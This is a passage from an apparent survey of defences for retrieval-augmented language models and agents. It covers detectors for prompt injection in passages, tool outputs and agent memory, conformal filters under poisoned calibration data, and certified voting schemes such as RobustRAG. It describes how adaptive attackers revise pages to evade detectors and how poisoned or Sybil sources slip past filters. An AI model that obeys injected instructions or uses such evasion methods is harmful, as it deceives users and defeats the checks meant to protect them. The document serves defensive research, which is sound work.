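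The main test used questions from Natural Questions, with up to three hostile passages among the five retrieved. Over 3,764 cases in which at least one hostile passage got through, removing any group of similar passages cut the attack's success rate from 57.6% to 16.7%. But benign passages about the same fact also resemble each other. The filter acted on 92% of attacked queries and 90% of benign ones, removing about half the passages, and accuracy without an attack fell from 32.8% to 19.2%. In most of the benign cases where the filter reduced accuracy, the removed group held the only supporting evidence. On HotpotQA, where questions combine facts from several passages, accuracy fell by only 1.6 points.

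The team also built a more selective version with conformal p-values, which test the null hypothesis that a query's results are benign. It ranks a new query's group score among those of 500 benign calibration queries and intervenes if the resulting p-value is at most $\alpha$. If benign queries are exchangeable with the calibration queries, it intervenes on at most a share $\alpha$ of them on average. This guarantee limits false alarms but not missed attacks. At $\alpha = 0.10$, this version intervened on about 10% of benign queries and kept accuracy at 30.8%, but it intervened on only 51% of attacked queries, and the attack succeeded 32.5% of the time.

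Li and colleagues then tested attacks chosen to lower the group score, on 937 queries. The attack success rate against the version that always filters rose from 18.0% to 21.9%. With a strict cutoff, set to intervene on about 5% of benign queries, the intervention rate on attacked queries fell from 33% to 13%, and the attack succeeded 50.5% of the time. They did not test an adversary who optimises against the complete system.

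### Tool outputs and tools

A detector's false-alarm rate on ordinary text is a poor guide to its rate on tool outputs. In *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), the detector ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of benign web pages and 1.2% of benign emails, but 30.1% and 66.9% of benign tool outputs on two agent benchmarks. On the first benchmark, it would have stopped 69.1% of tasks. False-alarm rates across the detectors tested ranged from 0% to over 90%.

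Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged less than 1% of benign tool outputs in the same tests. But in a separate comparison in *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026), it caught none of 250 instructions injected through tools, while ProtectAI v2 caught 66%.

Results vary similarly among scanners that inspect the tools themselves. *MalTool* (2026) reports that one scanner flagged no benign real-world tools, while two others flagged from 30% to over 50% of them in most categories. Two of the researchers inspected 200 flagged tools by hand and found no explicit malicious behaviour.

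### Memories that are simply false

An agent with persistent memory can retrieve a hostile item in every later session. *The Price of Safety* (2026) explains that filters can act when the agent stores an item, retrieves it or is about to use it. Karunanidhi tested filters at the first two points in Aegis, an open-source memory system from the researcher's own company. The test used 120 questions and 360 plain false statements, which made up 1.2% of the stored memories. The statements contained no instructions, and the attacker did not adapt.

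Aegis screens each memory before storing it. In its strongest configuration, this screen caught 83.2% of injected instructions and flagged 3.5% of benign sentences containing suspicious-looking words. It refused none of the 360 false statements, and the agent's accuracy fell from 85% to 30%. Karunanidhi argues that better text screening would not help, because nothing in the wording of such a statement shows that it is false. This seems right for a filter that sees only the text, but a filter that can check outside sources has more evidence.

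The second defence ranks memories by a weighted sum of their similarity to the query and a trust value for the channel they came through. With weights $w_s$ for similarity and $w_t$ for trust, and trust values that differ by 0.7, an untrusted memory outranks a trusted one if its similarity is higher by more than

$$\frac{0.7\,w_t}{w_s}.$$

With the default weights of 0.60 and 0.15, this margin was 0.175. The false memories had an advantage of 0.32, so the defence did almost nothing (32% accuracy). New weights of 0.45 and 0.35 raised the margin to 0.544 and accuracy to 47.5%. Karunanidhi then removed the false memories and labelled the genuine evidence as untrusted. With the new weights, none of that evidence reached the context for any of the 120 questions, and accuracy fell from 86% to 4%.

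False items can enter a shared memory without an adversary, when one agent repeats another's mistake. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*. For each of four models, teams of six agents worked through 100 fictional scenarios. Each cell gives the share of false claims admitted, then the share of true ones.

| Admission rule | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B | Claude Opus 5 |
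|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge | 100% / 100% | 98.8% / 97.5% | 32.5% / 32.3% | 47.3% / 43.5% |
| Authoritative source type | 16.1% / 48.1% | 14.5% / 46.3% | 13.7% / 13.3% | 12.0% / 34.8% |
| Two independent sources | 30.6% / 12.7% | 25.8% / 12.3% | 11.9% / 5.1% | 25.0% / 10.8% |

The judges admitted false claims as often as true ones or slightly more often, so they separated the two about as well as chance would. The rule requiring two independent sources rejected true claims more often than false ones. The source-type rule was the most useful, except with Llama, but it relies on accurate labels. When a reworded false claim carried an authoritative label, an agent answering from the shared memory repeated it in 70% of scenarios, compared with none when the label was "web".

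A single false claim that gets through can cause errors. When the memory held one false claim and no competing true claim, that agent asserted the false one in 97% to 99% of 553 trials.

### Proposals from other agents

When several agents answer the same question, a filter can drop proposals that lie too far from the rest. Xu, Ounis and colleagues (*Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, 2026) tested this against agents that gave the honest verdict with corrupted reasoning. They measured the angle between each proposal's numerical representation and the centre of the honest ones.

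Keeping 90% of honest proposals requires a cutoff of 0.992 radians. The four attack variants had median distances between 0.58 and 0.85, so this cutoff would admit more than half of each. Honest agents differed from each other more than the corruption moved a proposal. This is a measured example of the earlier limit on separating hostile from genuine scores.

GPT-4o as a judge, with a cutoff that flagged 5% of honest proposals, caught 3, 1, 4 and 5 out of ten attacks in the four variants. These samples are so small that the lowest result, 1 in 10, is compatible with a true rate from about 0.3% to 45%. In a larger test with 200 attacks and 400 honest proposals, a much simpler check that counts the words a proposal shares with the majority caught between 38% and 80% of attacks at the same false-alarm rate.

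Xu, Ounis and colleagues conclude that no admission filter can work on free-text reasoning this varied. Their word check seems to contradict this, although they acknowledge that an adversary could defeat it by copying the honest agents' words, and they did not test such an adversary. Restricting the output format also helped. In a test on only eight tasks, when agents had to answer in at most six words, the median distance between honest answers and their centre fell from 0.430 to 0.020, while the attacks stayed at about 0.69.

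### What a catch rate leaves open

Suppose a filter catches 180 of 200 independent test attacks. The Clopper–Pearson method then bounds its miss rate at about 14% with 95% confidence. This bound holds only for new attacks from the same source as the tested ones. A bound on the rate at which the filter drops honest items is usually safer to rely on, because honest authors don't adapt their writing to the filter.

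Even a large test can mislead if its hostile examples share an accidental feature. When Kumar and Sahaym removed one such feature from a benchmark's hostile passages, the miss rate of their rebuilt version of RAGuard, a published filter, rose from 19.1% to 76.3%. The search still returned 93% of the changed passages for their target queries.

An adversary can also revise an attack until it succeeds, as *BrowseSafe++* (2026) notes, while a fixed benchmark tests each attack only as written. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of four published detectors. Ghadamyari and Habibi let an attacker see Kev's scores while revising 200 pages, and every page ended up below both cutoffs in the table. The model obeyed only 3.5% of them, because instructions that no longer looked like instructions to an AI mostly stopped working, not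 because the filter blocked them.

Some filters are harder to defeat. *MINE* (2026) removes suspicious spans within a document. An attack designed with full knowledge of its algorithm and settings succeeded 4.8% of the time on one dataset and 23.2% on another with longer contexts. A different attack design could succeed more often.

Suppose a filter with a 90% catch rate screens a pool containing 20 hostile items and admits eight honest ones. If the tested rate still applies, it also admits two hostile items on average, but the risk depends on whether its misses are independent.

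| Case | Average hostile items admitted | Chance that at least one gets in | Chance that five or more get in | Average hostile share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 20 | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| Filter, independent misses | 2 | 88% | 4% | 19% |
| Filter, all 20 pass or fail together | 2 | 10% | 10% | 7% |
| Filter, adversary knows a wording that passes | 20 | 100% | 100% | 71% |

The filter greatly reduces the hostile share as long as the adversary doesn't respond to it. But if one hostile instruction can do the damage, an 88% chance of admitting at least one is little protection. In every row, up to 20 hostile items could still get in. Lowering that maximum requires a limit that doesn't depend on recognising hostile text, such as a cap on how much of the context untrusted sources may fill. Karunanidhi proposes such a cap for agent memory but has not built or tested it.

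## What can still be guaranteed if the number of hostile items is bounded?

A contamination budget is an assumed limit on the number of hostile items, whatever they contain. If that limit holds, a team can still guarantee coverage when part of the calibration set is poisoned, and can sometimes guarantee a correct answer when part of the context is poisoned. Confidence in either guarantee depends on how good the reasons are for believing the limit.

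### Altered calibration scores

Split conformal filtering sets its cutoff at the $r$-th smallest of $n$ nonconformity scores, where $r = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. An adversary who can change up to $k$ of these scores to any value can make the filter drop evidence by replacing the highest scores with very low ones, which lowers the cutoff. With 99 snippets and $\alpha = 0.10$, $r$ is 90, and nine changed scores can lower coverage from 90% to 81%.

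The remedy is to use the $(r+k)$-th smallest score instead. Let $s_{(r)}$ be the $r$-th smallest of the original scores. At most $r-1$ original scores lie below it, and the adversary can move at most $k$ more below it. At most $r+k-1$ of the scores the team sees are therefore below $s_{(r)}$, so the $(r+k)$-th smallest score the team sees, $\tilde s_{(r+k)}$, satisfies

$$\tilde s_{(r+k)} \ge s_{(r)}.$$

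The filter then admits everything the untampered cutoff would have admitted, and coverage is again at least $1-\alpha$. The inequality holds for every possible change, so it doesn't matter what the adversary knows.

With 99 scores, of which up to $k$ may be hostile, the corrected rank is $90+k$, which exists only up to $k = 9$. If ten scores may be hostile, the filter has to admit everything. In general, the largest tolerable share of altered scores is slightly below the tolerated miss rate $\alpha$. If more than $k$ scores are altered, coverage falls gradually, by at most one percentage point per extra altered score in this example.

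The correction makes the filter admit more irrelevant material even when nobody has tampered with the data. Allowing for five altered scores out of 99 raises the actual coverage to 95%, and allowing for nine raises it to 99%. The correction gives less protection against an adversary who wants a looser cutoff. With a budget of four altered scores, the adversary can't push the cutoff beyond the 98th smallest original score. With a budget of five, the adversary can choose the cutoff and make the filter admit everything.

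Adversaries can also add or remove examples. The same counting argument gives a rank for each case.

| What the adversary did to up to $k$ scores | Rank to use when the team sees $n$ scores | Rank for $n=99$, $k=5$ | Largest $k$ before the filter must admit everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed them | $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil + k$ | 95 | 9 |
| Removed them | $\lceil (n+k+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ | 95 | 10 |
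| Added them | $\lceil (n-k+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil + k$ | 91 | 90 |

Added examples do little harm to coverage because the genuine hard examples stay in the set. They can still loosen the cutoff, though.

The budget has to count altered scores rather than hostile documents. If a system divides each score by the highest score for its query, a single hostile page that ranks first for many calibration queries changes the scores of all the relevant passages for those queries.

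Conformal p-values allow a similar repair. If an adversary may have altered $k$ of the irrelevant calibration scores, adding $k$ to the numerator keeps each p-value valid:

$$p_j = \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{1 + k + \#\{i : S_i \ge s_j\}}{n+1}\right).$$

The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure then keeps its bound, since it allows any dependence among the p-values. But with a budget of five hostile items, admitting a single passage from ten at level 0.2 takes 878 irrelevant calibration items, compared with 146 for clean data.

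### Small changes and poisoned training data

*Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) studies an adversary who can alter up to $k$ calibration inputs, each by a limited amount, or flip up to $k$ labels. The method searches for the most cautious cutoff that any clean dataset within those limits could have produced. Using this cutoff keeps coverage at or above its target. When the limit on each change is tight, the cutoff can be stricter than the rank correction alone would make it.

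For example, the earlier filter with 19 calibration snippets had a relevance cutoff of 0.58. If no altered score can have moved by more than 0.05, a cutoff of 0.53 is safe however many scores the adversary altered. This cutoff admits seven of the ten passages in the running example instead of six, whereas the rank correction would have to admit everything after two alterations. But a limit of 0.05 would be hard to justify for text that an adversary can rewrite freely.

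Coverage is an average, so it can hold even if tampering changes the result for a particular item. Scholten and Günnemann (2024), in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, aim to protect individual results. They split 1,000 calibration images into 22 parts by image content and compute a set of plausible labels from each part. At a 90% target, they keep a label if it appears in at least 18 of the 22 sets. Adding, deleting or relabelling one image affects only one part, so a label that appears in all 22 sets is still kept after four such changes. For a passage filter, the same rule would mean computing 22 cutoffs and using the fifth strictest.

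To protect against poisoned training data, they also train 100 classifiers on separate parts of the training set and use their votes as the score. The table shows results for CIFAR-10, a collection of images in ten classes.

| Data the adversary can poison | Measured coverage | Average labels per set | Changes allowed | Sets guaranteed to lose no label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 90.2% | 0.94 | 4 | over 93% |
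| Training | 90.7% | 3.18 | 4 | over 34% |
| Both | 92% | 3.41 | 3 in each | over 31% |

Protecting the calibration data hardly enlarged the sets, whose average size is below 1 because some were empty. Protecting the training data more than tripled their size, probably because each classifier was trained on only about a hundredth of the images.

The proof that these sets keep 90% coverage on clean data wrongly assumes that the 22 votes are independent. They all concern the same new item, so an unusual item can fail many of them at once. If each part has nine examples, the minimum the method allows, the fifth-strictest cutoff covers only about 84% of new items. The shortfall is smaller with the roughly 45 examples per part in the experiment.

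A team that needs only average coverage can use the rank correction, which changes the cutoff less. With 1,000 calibration scores and four alterations, the cutoff moves from the 901st smallest score to the 905th.

### Answering from one passage at a time

A clean calibration set doesn't stop hostile passages from entering the context. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) accept that some will get in and limit how much those passages can change the answer. In their system, RobustRAG, the model answers the question once for each passage, using only that passage, and software combines the answers.

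For multiple-choice questions, it takes a majority vote. Hostile passages in a top-10 list push out the lowest-ranked honest ones and add their own votes. If the top answer leads by more than $h$ votes among the remaining honest passages, $h$ hostile passages can't change the result, whatever they contain. For example, if nine honest passages remain, one hostile passage can't change the result of a 5-to-3 split with one abstention, but it can turn a 5-to-4 split into a tie.

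Free-text answers are harder to count because "Everest" and "Mount Everest is the highest" are different strings. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer and keeps those that reach a threshold. The model then writes the final answer from these keywords, without seeing the passages. If the threshold is two and one passage is hostile, the adversary controls only whether keywords found in exactly one honest answer are kept, because those found in two or more are always kept and those found in none are always dropped. The certification procedure can therefore generate an answer for every possible combination and certify the worst one. It counts a query as uncertified if there are more than 15 such keywords.

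Another version runs the model on each passage separately and adds up the probabilities it gives to each possible next token. A probability can't exceed 1, so $h$ hostile passages can change the lead of one token over another by at most $h$.

The table shows results for Llama-2-7B with ten passages, one of them hostile. RobustRAG used voting for the multiple-choice questions and keywords for the rest. Certified accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly under every possible attack within the budget.

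| Task | Ordinary RAG, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| Natural Questions, short answers | 57% | 56% | 31% |
| Biographies, score out of 100 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |

Certified accuracy is a worst-case figure, and the attacks that were tested did less damage. Under one prompt-injection attack on short RealtimeQA answers, accuracy was 64% with RobustRAG and 1% with ordinary RAG. The certificates are exact for the tested questions, but each question-answering task had only 100 questions, and the biography task had only 50 biographies. For new questions of the same kind, a certified accuracy of 34% is consistent with a true figure of about 25% to 44%.

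Xiang and colleagues compute these certificates from search results known to be clean, which a live system doesn't have. A live system that decides by vote can use a stricter test. If at most $h$ of the votes it sees are hostile, replacing them with honest votes changes the lead by at most $2h$. A lead of three is therefore enough when at most one passage is hostile.

RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG. In *RAGPart & RAGMask*, Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) object to this slowdown and to two assumptions: that each relevant document answers the question by itself, and that the search returns enough relevant documents. Tests in *RAGSentinel* by Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) support the objection to the first assumption. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several passages, RobustRAG's accuracy without an attack was 55% to 57%, compared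 with 71% to 76% for ordinary RAG.

Voting requires several sufficient passages, which also affects the choice of admission rule. In the running example, Benjamini–Hochberg at level 0.1 admits two relevant passages, and the conformal cutoff at 0.58 admits four. If every relevant passage gives the right answer and the irrelevant ones abstain, the vote withstands one hostile passage under Benjamini–Hochberg and three under the conformal cutoff. If only one passage contains the answer, no vote can guarantee the right result against even one hostile passage.

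The certificate covers only the final text. If the model can call tools while it reads each passage, a hostile instruction can trigger a harmful tool call before the vote.

### Keeping passages that don't contradict each other

Reducing answers to keywords discards a lot of information, which explains the lower biography scores. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses the separate answers only to decide which passages to keep. A smaller language model checks every pair of answers for a contradiction. The system then finds the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other, breaking ties in favor of higher-ranked passages, and gives the main model their full text.

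With a perfect contradiction detector, this method selects exactly the honest passages whenever they are the majority, assuming that honest answers agree with each other and contradict the hostile ones. It would still keep a passage that adds a false detail without contradicting anything.

Shen and colleagues also prove a result for imperfect detectors when at most a fifth of the passages are hostile. Let $m$ be the number of honest passages. The detector's rate of false contradictions between honest answers, $\epsilon_1$, and its rate of missed contradictions between honest and hostile answers, $\epsilon_2$, must satisfy

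$$\epsilon_1 < \frac{\mu}{m}, \qquad \epsilon_2 < \frac{(1-\mu)m - 1}{(1+\delta)\,e\,m}$$

for some $\mu$ between 0 and 1/2 and some $\delta$ between 0 and 1. The chance that a hostile passage gets in then shrinks exponentially as the number of passages grows.

With ten passages, two of them hostile, $\epsilon_1$ must be below 6.25% and $\epsilon_2$ below about 32%, and they can't both be close to their limits at once. With 20 passages and four hostile ones, the limit for $\epsilon_1$ falls to 3.1%. The detector in the experiments classifies about 91% of ordinary sentence pairs correctly and 70% of deliberately difficult ones. These figures don't measure $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ directly, but they give little reason to think the conditions hold. The theorem also requires a sufficiently large number of passages and gives no failure probability for ten.

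The measured results are better than the theorem suggests. The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini given ten passages, with one instruction injected into either the first or the last passage. The Natural Questions figures are percent accuracy, and the biography figures are scores out of 100.

| Method | Natural Questions: clean | First | Last | Biographies: clean | First | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
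| Ordinary RAG | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| RobustRAG | 60.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

In the table, ReliabilityRAG loses almost no quality on clean queries and has the best score under every attack. Unlike RobustRAG's certificates, these scores apply only to the attacks tested.

For longer lists, the team draws 20 random pairs of passages, favouring higher-ranked ones, and looks for agreement among the 20 resulting answers. With their weights and 50 passages, the top passage appears in about four of the 20 pairs on average, and the last one almost never does. This sampling protects well against hostile passages near the bottom of the list and less well against one at the top.

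### Agreement between embeddings

Answering from every passage separately is slow, so other methods look for agreement among numerical representations. In *PRA-RAG*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) form every subset of $n$ passages from the $K$ retrieved ones and represent each as a vector. They find the subset whose vector is at the centre of the smallest ball containing more than half of the vectors, then give the model a weighted average of that subset's passage embeddings.

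The method needs a majority of subsets to be free of hostile passages. With $h$ hostile passages, this means

$$\binom{K-h}{n} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{K}{n}.$$

A majority of honest passages is not enough, since one hostile passage spoils every subset that contains it.

| Passages | Hostile | Subset size | Clean subsets | Condition met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 3 | 35 of 56 | yes |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 28 of 45 | yes |
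| 10 | 2 | 3 | 56 of 120 | no |
| 20 | 4 | 3 | 560 of 1,140 | no |
| 20 | 4 | 5 | 4,368 of 15,504 | no |

Tan and colleagues tested 20 passages with 20% of them poisoned, which fails the condition for every subset size they used. Attacks still succeeded at most 3% of the time, so the guarantee can't explain the result. These attacks probably produced text that was easy to separate from honest text.

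Even when the condition holds, the theorem only limits how far the selected vector can move and doesn't guarantee a correct answer. For Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, the average limit under one attack was 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees, which leaves room for a large change in meaning. The paper states that the guarantee doesn't require clean and poisoned passages to be separable, but its appendix says separability is necessary to ensure that the method selects a clean subset.

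The loss of accuracy on clean queries varied by model. On Natural Questions, accuracy fell from 61% to 60% with Mistral-7B and from 67% to 53% with Vicuna-7B. With eight passages, the method took about 6 seconds per query, compared with 27 for RobustRAG in the same tests. With 16 passages, checking every subset took 68 seconds, while sampling 200 subsets took 11.

RAGSentinel measures how each document changes the internal state of a separate encoder that reads it with the query. It subtracts the average change, finds a robust centre of what remains and keeps the documents nearest that centre, up to half of the total. Quan and colleagues prove that every document kept is honest if the honest documents are a majority, agree closely enough with each other and are far enough from the hostile ones.

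The conditions are much stricter than they first appear. Let $D$ be the distance between the average honest change and the average hostile change, and let $w$ be the largest distance between any two honest ones. Subtracting the overall average leaves the honest documents with an average of length $hD/K$. The theorem requires this length to exceed $Kw/(K-2h)$, which means

$$D > \frac{K^2}{h(K-2h)}\,w.$$

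With one hostile document among ten, the theorem applies only if the hostile change is more than 12.5 times as far from the honest average as any two honest changes are from each other. Real search results are unlikely to be so uniform. The theorem also doesn't cover queries with no hostile documents, because the honest average is then zero.

In tests with one hostile document among ten, attacks succeeded 3% to 11% of the time. Accuracy on clean queries fell by 0 to 5 percentage points with Mistral-7B but by 7 to 15 with Llama-3.1-8B. The method roughly doubled the time per query. The defence still worked well when Quan and colleagues tested it against attackers who knew the algorithm, but none of these attackers could query the encoder.

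RAGPart addresses documents that are only partly hostile, such as a page with a few added words that make it rank higher. It splits each document into fragments, averages the embeddings of different combinations of fragments and runs a search with each combination. It then returns the documents that appear most often in the results. Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge that this method loses the voting guarantee it was based on. A hostile document that comes second in every search wins no votes for first place but still appears in every top-five list. Returning only one document restores the guarantee but makes the search much less useful. If the whole document is hostile, every fragment is too, so a limit on hostile fragments doesn't apply.

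### Where a contamination budget comes from

All these guarantees assume a limit on the number of hostile items, but no statistical procedure can estimate that number if hostile items look like honest ones. For web search, Xiang and colleagues argue that an attacker is unlikely to control all the top-ranked sites. Shen and colleagues add that search companies have spent more than two decades fighting manipulation. Both arguments rely on a search engine that considers a site's reputation, so they don't apply to a system that ranks wiki pages only by similarity to the query.

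A system can also enforce a limit on how many items it admits from each source. If the limit is $c$ and at most $s$ sources are hostile, at most $cs$ admitted items are hostile. Similarly, RobustRAG could give each source one vote, so that the budget counts hostile sources instead of passages. For tools, the natural source is the server. The limit can exclude relevant evidence. If the relevant passages at ranks 1, 2 and 4 in the running example come from one manual, a limit of one passage per source reduces recall from 4/4 to 2/4.

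Limits per source work only if the system can reliably tell where each item came from. A digital signature can show which publisher issued an item and prevent outsiders from posing as that publisher. It can't show that the publisher is honest or that nobody has broken into its systems.

One person can control many sources, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. If new sources are free, a limit on passages per source doesn't bound how many passages that person can place. Someone with ten web domains can put one passage on each and fill a ten-passage list without breaking a limit of one per source. Signatures don't prevent this, because each domain can have its own valid key.

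The objection is weaker when an organisation approves every source in advance. The budget is then a claim about a known list, for example that no more than two of ten approved suppliers are compromised. If each has a 5% chance of being compromised, independently of the others, the claim is false with probability 1.2%. If all ten use the same hosting company and an intruder there can alter everything, a 5% chance of such an intrusion makes the claim false with probability 5%. In general, if the budget is exceeded with probability $\beta$, a coverage guarantee of $1-\alpha$ weakens to $1-\alpha-\beta$.

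### Making hostile items unprofitable

Another way to limit hostile items is to charge for entry. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (Shi, Bates and Wainwright, 2024) studies how costs and rewards affect who submits evidence to a test. Its main example is a drug company that pays for a clinical trial and profits if the regulator approves the drug.

Suppose a supplier pays $C$ to submit an item and earns $R$ if the system admits it. The system admits an item if its p-value is at most $\tau$, so an irrelevant item gets in with probability at most $\tau$. A supplier who knows an item is irrelevant expects to earn at most $\tau R - C$. If $\tau$ is below $C/R$, submitting it loses money on average. With a fee of 1 dollar and a reward of 10 dollars, $\tau$ has to be below 0.1 to guarantee this loss.

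Most suppliers are less certain than this. Shi and colleagues assume that they submit only if they expect to be at least as well off as by staying out, so the decision to submit reveals something about their private beliefs. For a supplier who cares only about average profit, the chance of admission must be at least $C/R$. Since irrelevant items rarely pass, the supplier must think the item has a reasonable chance of being relevant. If those beliefs are accurate and the reward is fixed, the share of admitted items that are irrelevant is at most

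$$\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}\left(\frac{R}{C} - 1\right).$$

With the same fee and reward, this is 9.1% for $\tau = 0.01$ and 47% for $\tau = 0.05$. The theory also covers uncertain rewards and suppliers who dislike risk.

A profit-seeking supplier gains nothing by splitting into many sources, as long as each submission costs $C$. If the supplier submits $M$ irrelevant items and earns in total at most $R$ times the number admitted, its expected profit is at most $M(\tau R - C)$, which is still negative when $\tau$ is below $C/R$.

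The argument fails if the adversary is indifferent to cost, because the decision to submit is then no longer evidence about the item. Such an adversary may submit only hostile items, in which case every item they get admitted is hostile. Even with $\tau = 0.01$, 100 independent attempts get at least one item admitted 63% of the time. An adversary who cares about cost but stands to gain $1 million is almost as hard to deter with a $1 fee. Deterring them would require a threshold below one in a million, and a conformal p-value that small needs about a million calibration items.

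The theory also assumes that irrelevant items pass with probability at most $\tau$, which may not hold for text written to pass. If an adversary can write a passage that always passes, the attack is profitable whenever the reward exceeds the fee. A fee high enough to prevent this would also keep out honest authors who earn nothing from being read.

Entry costs still limit an adversary with a finite budget, even one who doesn't mind losing the money. With $10,000 and a price of $100 per verified source, they can control at most 100 sources. Voting makes a successful attack more expensive, because the adversary needs at least four hostile passages to tie or overturn a vote in which four honest passages agree. But the limit of 100 applies to the whole system, so the adversary can aim all 100 sources at one query, where ten are enough to fill the list.
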